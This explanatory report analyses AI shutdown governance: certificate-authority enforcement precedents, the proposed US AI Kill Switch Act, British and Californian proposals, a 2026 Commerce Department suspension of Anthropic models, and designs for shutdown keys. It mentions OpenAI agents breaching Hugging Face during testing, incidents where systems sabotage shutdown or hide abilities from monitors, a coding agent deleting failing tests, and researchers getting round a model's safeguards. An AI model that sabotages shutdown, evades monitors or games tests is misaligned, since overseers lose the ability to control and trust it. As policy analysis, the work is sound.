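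Outsiders have the most trouble verifying that a model has been shut down. If a regulator orders a developer to shut down a dangerous model, the developer could close the public service and send the regulator accurate logs showing that customer traffic has fallen to zero. It could still leave one copy running on a research cluster, where the model is halfway through a valuable project. To find that copy, an inspector would have to know about the cluster, get access to it, and recognise the model under whatever name the researchers have given it.

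A developer under commercial pressure is more likely to find a reading of the rule that lets it carry on, while the staff who know about it keep quiet, than to plan to cheat. Two well-documented examples come from certificate authorities, which, like developers, held their own keys and reported on their own conduct.

### WoSign and Symantec

WoSign was a Chinese certificate authority that the main browsers trusted. From 1 January 2016, industry rules banned new certificates that used SHA-1, a hash function that researchers expected to fail soon. Some customers' equipment couldn't handle anything newer, so certificate authorities could make money by breaking the rule. WoSign kept issuing SHA-1 certificates in 2016 and dated them December 2015. The signatures were valid because a signer can put any date in a certificate before signing it.

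Outsiders worked out what had happened. In August 2016 GitHub, a site where programmers store code, told Google that WoSign had issued a certificate for one of its domains without permission. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, investigated in public. Its staff and volunteers found a suspicious cluster of certificates dated the same Sunday in December. One of them, for an Australian payment company, seemed to have come into use about six months later. They also found that WoSign had bought another certificate authority, StartCom, without disclosing the purchase. Mozilla lost confidence in WoSign's auditor, the Hong Kong office of Ernst & Young, and stopped accepting its audits.

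Mozilla and Google decided to reject any certificate from WoSign or StartCom dated after 21 October 2016. The companies could evade this penalty by backdating certificates, as WoSign had already done, because browsers would read the date from the certificate itself. Mozilla therefore warned that any further backdating would immediately end its trust in both companies.

Symantec, an American security company, was a much bigger target. In September 2015 Google found in the public certificate logs that Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without asking Google. Symantec said its staff had made it for a test. It first reported 23 such certificates and eventually more than 2,500, mostly for unregistered domain names. Google made Symantec log every new certificate from June 2016, and in January 2017 an independent researcher, Andrew Ayer, used the logs to find more improperly issued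 certificates. Symantec had let partner companies check applicants and hadn't supervised them properly. Google estimated that at least 30,000 certificates were affected, while Symantec insisted that only 127 were wrongly issued.

Google proposed a penalty for Symantec, a very large certificate authority, in March 2017. Chrome stopped accepting new certificates from Symantec's old systems that December, and rejected the last of the existing ones in October 2018. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to DigiCert. Google was able to revoke trust in an authority of that size, but the process took 19 months.

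The browser makers could impose these penalties without any cooperation from the companies they were punishing. Google could cut Symantec off by changing Chrome. Websites could buy certificates elsewhere. The evidence was public too, so Symantec couldn't settle the matter by sending Google a reassuring report. (Google was not a neutral judge. It had recently set up its own certificate authority, and Symantec complained of being singled out.)

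An AI authoriser that issues expiring licences would have power over a developer much like the power browser makers have over certificate authorities, because it could refuse the next licence. But it would have much less evidence to go on, since a company can run a model for years without showing it to anyone, while certificates are only useful if they are shown to strangers. If the developer holds the only shutdown key, nobody else has this kind of power over it.

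### The AI Kill Switch Act

The main American proposal would leave developers in control of the shutdown mechanism. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in. The text that Lieu's office posted would require a covered company to be able to stop a system from producing output, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The company would also have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law.

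An emergency order would work like this:

1. The Secretary of Homeland Security consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determines that a "covered incident" has occurred.
2. The Secretary orders the company to take action in proportion to the incident, up to a full shutdown.
3. The company carries out the order. As soon as practicable it must also preserve the model's parameters and operating records, notify users, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied.
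4. The department verifies this through an audit, operating data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review.
5. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

The bill creates a legal stop command that only the company can carry out, and it does not mention signatures or keys. Step 4 is the best protection against a developer that keeps a spare copy on its research cluster, since the department can send inspectors and subpoena documents. But the duty to verify begins when the company confirms, so a company can delay the mandatory audit by stalling. The department could still investigate under its general powers and seek a daily fine.

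The bill would also exempt from freedom-of-information laws any nonpublic information that companies submit. That protects trade secrets and security details, but few outsiders would be able to do what Ayer did with Symantec's certificates. Congress would get a report on each emergency order.

Under another clause, a technical defect that causes a violation does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is sensible for a late form, but it might also mean that a company owes nothing when its shutdown mechanism fails during an emergency, as long as it repairs the mechanism within those 30 days.

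The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents throttling, or slowing a system down, as a required capability, but the bill's text lists it as one of several graduated measures that the Secretary must consider requiring. Another is to move users to a backup or an earlier version of the model, which would help the hospitals that otherwise make a shutdown so hard to order.

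### When would the Act apply?

Under the bill, a covered incident is any of four things: sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, a system's concealment of its abilities or actions from a monitor, or a loss of control. The last category is very broad, because it includes a system pursuing any goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A coding agent that deletes a failing test to make its work look finished might qualify. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that kill-switch proposals leave it dangerously unclear who acts, what they shut off and when. The bill is fairly clear about who acts, but when they act would depend heavily on the Secretary's judgement.

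The bill covers all four kinds of incident only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults, and without some exclusion every successful safety test would count as an emergency. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach that prompted the bill might therefore fall outside it. A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. OpenAI's lawyer would point to "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. An amendment could settle this by excluding only events whose effects stay inside the test.

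Coverage is the other large gap. A system counts if the computing power used to develop it would cost over $100 million at current American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to third parties through a hosted service or something similar, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. These conditions seem to leave out several kinds of system:

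- a model that a company uses only internally, perhaps to do its research
- the first model from a new company, which had no revenue last year
- a model that people download and run for themselves, if a download isn't a "similar mechanism"
- a model that a government agency builds for its own use

The first case is arguable, because the bill could mean that a company which qualifies through its public models, as OpenAI would, must be able to stop all its large systems, including unreleased ones. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill more narrowly, as covering only systems offered to third parties. The department could close some of these gaps itself, because the bill requires it to update both definitions within 90 days and then every year. It would also need to watch the cost test, since a fall in cloud prices would take some systems below $100 million without making them less dangerous.

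### Would the fines deter anyone?

The fine for defying an emergency order could be up to $20 million a day, and for other violations up to $2 million. The Wall Street Journal reported OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of November as about $50 billion, or $137 million a day. The maximum daily fine is therefore about 15% of OpenAI's daily revenue.

A shutdown order might cover only one model, and running that model costs money. If it brings in a share $s$ of revenue, and the company keeps a fraction $m$ of that after running costs, then defiance pays on a simple comparison whenever

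$$137\,s\,m > 20.$$

If $m$ is one half (an invented figure), the model would have to bring in more than 29% of OpenAI's revenue. A flagship model could well do so. The smallest company the bill covers has revenue of $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, so the same fine is 15 times its daily revenue. The penalty is therefore severe for small developers and mild for those with the most computing power. A cap set as a percentage of revenue would avoid this disparity.

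Open defiance is still unlikely, because the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the order, and executives who ignored the court could be jailed for contempt. The fine matters more for quiet, partial disobedience, where the company also considers its chance of being caught. If it thinks inspectors have a one-in-four chance of finding the spare copy, a $20 million fine deters it about as much as a certain fine of $5 million.

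The bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November. House Democrats had just elected Lieu chair of their caucus, and he wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends in early January. Otherwise he will have to introduce it again.

### California and Britain

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an executive order on 18 September calling for recommendations on AI oversight, including a possible kill switch. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) names four advisers and two main proposals under consideration. The first would make companies build an emergency shutoff for their most advanced models. The second would place independent third parties inside the companies to verify their safety frameworks and assess their tests. The second deals more directly with a developer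 that supplies its own evidence. Third parties who work in the building might know about the research cluster, but they might also become friendly with the people they check, so it would help if the state chose and paid them.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed giving ministers power over data centres rather than over AI developers. His amendment to a cybersecurity bill, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026), would let a minister direct the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had contributed to a security or operational failure that posed a catastrophic risk. The campaign group ControlAI helped draft the amendment, as it describes in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

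Sobel's version has some practical advantages over the American bill. If the developer and the data centre are separate companies, a developer that refuses to stop can't prevent the data centre from cutting the power. Operators would have to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure channel open to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. Such exercises are the best way to avoid the problem at the bank Anderson describes, where staff had forgotten the procedure for the bank's own master keys. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of giving a direction. If officials went further and closed premises or turned systems off themselves, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the requirements or order compensation.

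In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers, which he called a "vital safety net" (ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*). The government rejected the idea in September, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if it stayed available or somebody developed it elsewhere (Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026, relaying a BBC report). This is true of a model hosted abroad, but it is a weaker argument against stopping a system that is attacking a hospital from a British data centre. Ministers chose instead to improve their knowledge of incidents, with their own amendment on 19 October (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). MPs were still voting on the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November (Ayes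 and Noes, 2026).

### A shutdown by letter

The United States has already shut down two leading AI models without a new law or a cryptographic switch. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model anywhere in the world.

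Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, and announced this the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the practical effect "a global kill switch".

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way round Fable's safeguards. According to Rozenshtein, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks said the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the problem a narrow flaw that exposed minor vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that, in its tests, several older and weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce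 the one working demonstration of an attack. These findings are specific enough for others to check, though they come from the company with the most to lose. The government published neither its evidence nor the letter.

On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about flaws, and computing power for joint research. Some of those commitments continued existing work. But a company cannot easily refuse demands while its best products are switched off, and a future authoriser could use the same pressure to win concessions unrelated to safety.

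The order's legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that the department relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but applied the licence requirement to every foreign person in the world. The department also treated remote use of a model as an export, although its published opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had said that remote access to cloud software was not one. Congress was still considering a bill to grant the power that the department claimed in its letter. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Rozenshtein still considers the legal framework plausible on its face, but thinks Congress should replace such letters with defined standards and a proper process.

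Some observers suspected a grudge, because the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department could end such speculation by publishing its reasons. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), which is some evidence against a grudge. Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that nobody should read the order as a deliberate switch against Europe. He may well be right about the motive, but a European hospital that relied on Fable would still have lost access to it.

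A government can shut down a model worldwide within hours if the model runs on its developer's servers and the developer obeys the law. A cryptographic gate would not have made the June shutdown much faster. It would have mattered if Anthropic had refused, or if a thief or a foreign government had been running the model. It would also make a mistaken or malicious order harder to resist.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require more process than the June letter did, since the Secretary would have to identify an incident and report to Congress. A user getting round a safeguard probably wouldn't count as a covered incident. But the bill leaves the export power in place, so an official who found the new procedure inconvenient could still send a letter. The threat behind the letter would also be stronger, because wilful breaches of export controls can lead to up to 20 years in prison, while the bill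 has only civil penalties.

### Is a shutdown key too dangerous to create?

Nvidia opposes building kill switches or backdoors into its chips. It stated its case in August 2025, days after China's internet regulator had questioned it about alleged backdoors in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia therefore had a commercial reason to reassure buyers, but its argument still merits consideration. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls a built-in switch a "permanent flaw beyond user control" and a single point of failure that hostile actors would try to take over. It compares such a switch to a remote control for a car's parking brake that the dealer keeps after the sale. Nvidia's chips are used in hospital scanners and air-traffic systems as well as AI data centres.

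Its main historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government announced in 1993. The chip would encrypt phone calls while letting investigators with legal authority listen in. Each chip had its own key, and the government planned to split a copy between two agencies, one in the Commerce Department and one in the Treasury, so an investigator would need both halves. This arrangement is called key escrow. Every call also carried a data field that identified the chip, so investigators would know which key to request.

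In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that the Clipper chip did too little to check the field that let investigators recover the encryption key. Without breaking the cipher, a user could substitute a false field and keep the encryption while shutting investigators out. Few people wanted the chip, and the government abandoned it within a few years.

The flaw Blaze found let the chip's owner escape the government's control. Nvidia treats this history as proof that backdoors let attackers in, but escape by the owner is the more relevant warning for AI licences, because their main adversary is also the owner.

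Other critics of key escrow come closer to Nvidia's point. In 1997, eleven specialists, including Blaze and Ross Anderson, argued in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* that a store of other people's keys would attract thieves and tempt insiders, and that nobody knew how to run one securely on the scale governments wanted. Events in Greece later supported them. Vodafone's supplier had built wiretapping functions into the company's Greek network for lawful use by the police. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders took over those functions and listened to more than 100 phones, including the prime minister's.

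Someone who steals an escrow key can read messages for years without anyone noticing, but a stolen shutdown key can't be used to stop a hospital's chips without the hospital noticing at once. What a thief can do with a shutdown key depends on the type of switch. If chips obey signed stop commands, the thief can stop them, as Nvidia fears. With a dead-man's switch like Petrie's, a stolen key can only keep chips running, and an attacker who wanted to stop other people's chips for good would have to destroy every copy of the key. Nvidia's objection is therefore strongest against a stop command with one permanent key. It still has some force against a dead-man's switch, because the authoriser can stop everyone's chips by doing nothing.

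### Protecting a key from the people who hold it

Supporters of gated controls usually offer three replies: quorums, keys with limited reach, and independent audits.

A quorum of dissimilar holders is a good defence against a lone thief, but against misuse by the authoriser it has an odd property. If $k$ of $n$ holders must sign each licence, then any

$$n-k+1$$

of them can stop the chips by refusing. Under a three-of-five rule, it takes three holders to start the chips and three to stop them. Under a five-of-five rule, one holder can stop everything. A rule that makes unauthorised running harder thus makes an unjustified shutdown easier, and three of five looks like a reasonable compromise.

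The key holders also need to answer to different authorities. The two Clipper agencies both answered to the president, so splitting the key gave little protection against a president who wanted to misuse it. A government can compel key holders on its own territory to cooperate, possibly in secret. This would be harder if two or three of the five holders were in other countries, but those countries could then block licences for reasons of their own. Members of a treaty might accept that risk, but a government acting alone probably wouldn't.

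Keys with limited reach, such as Petrie's separate keys for each batch of chips, contain the damage from a theft or a mistake. Similar precision would have helped in June, when Anthropic could only comply with an order about foreigners by cutting off Americans as well. But precision also makes misuse politically easier. The June order hurt American customers, which gave the government a reason to settle quickly. An authoriser that could cut off only one foreign country, or one company the president disliked, would face less pressure at home. Limited keys therefore help against the hackers Nvidia fears but do little to prevent misuse by governments.

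Of the three, only independent audit does much about a lying developer. A paid annual inspection is not enough, as the case of WoSign's auditor showed. The public logs worked better because anyone could search them, including competitors and people with a grievance. Officials need the same scrutiny. In June the public learned about the order from Anthropic, but a more timid company might have blamed a technical fault. A log of licences could include refusals, each with a dated reason, and these could be published after a short delay if secrecy was necessary.

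An audit comes after the event, but the owner of idle chips needs help sooner. Only a court or another independent body could overrule the authoriser in time, and longer licences give the owner more time to reach one. With seven-day licences, an owner whose renewal is refused at a random moment has three and a half days on average to find a judge before the chips stop. DigiCert's customer needed less than a day. However, a system that really is dangerous also keeps running during that time. A separate emergency stop would shorten the wait, but it would bring back the stop command and the problem of who should hold its key.
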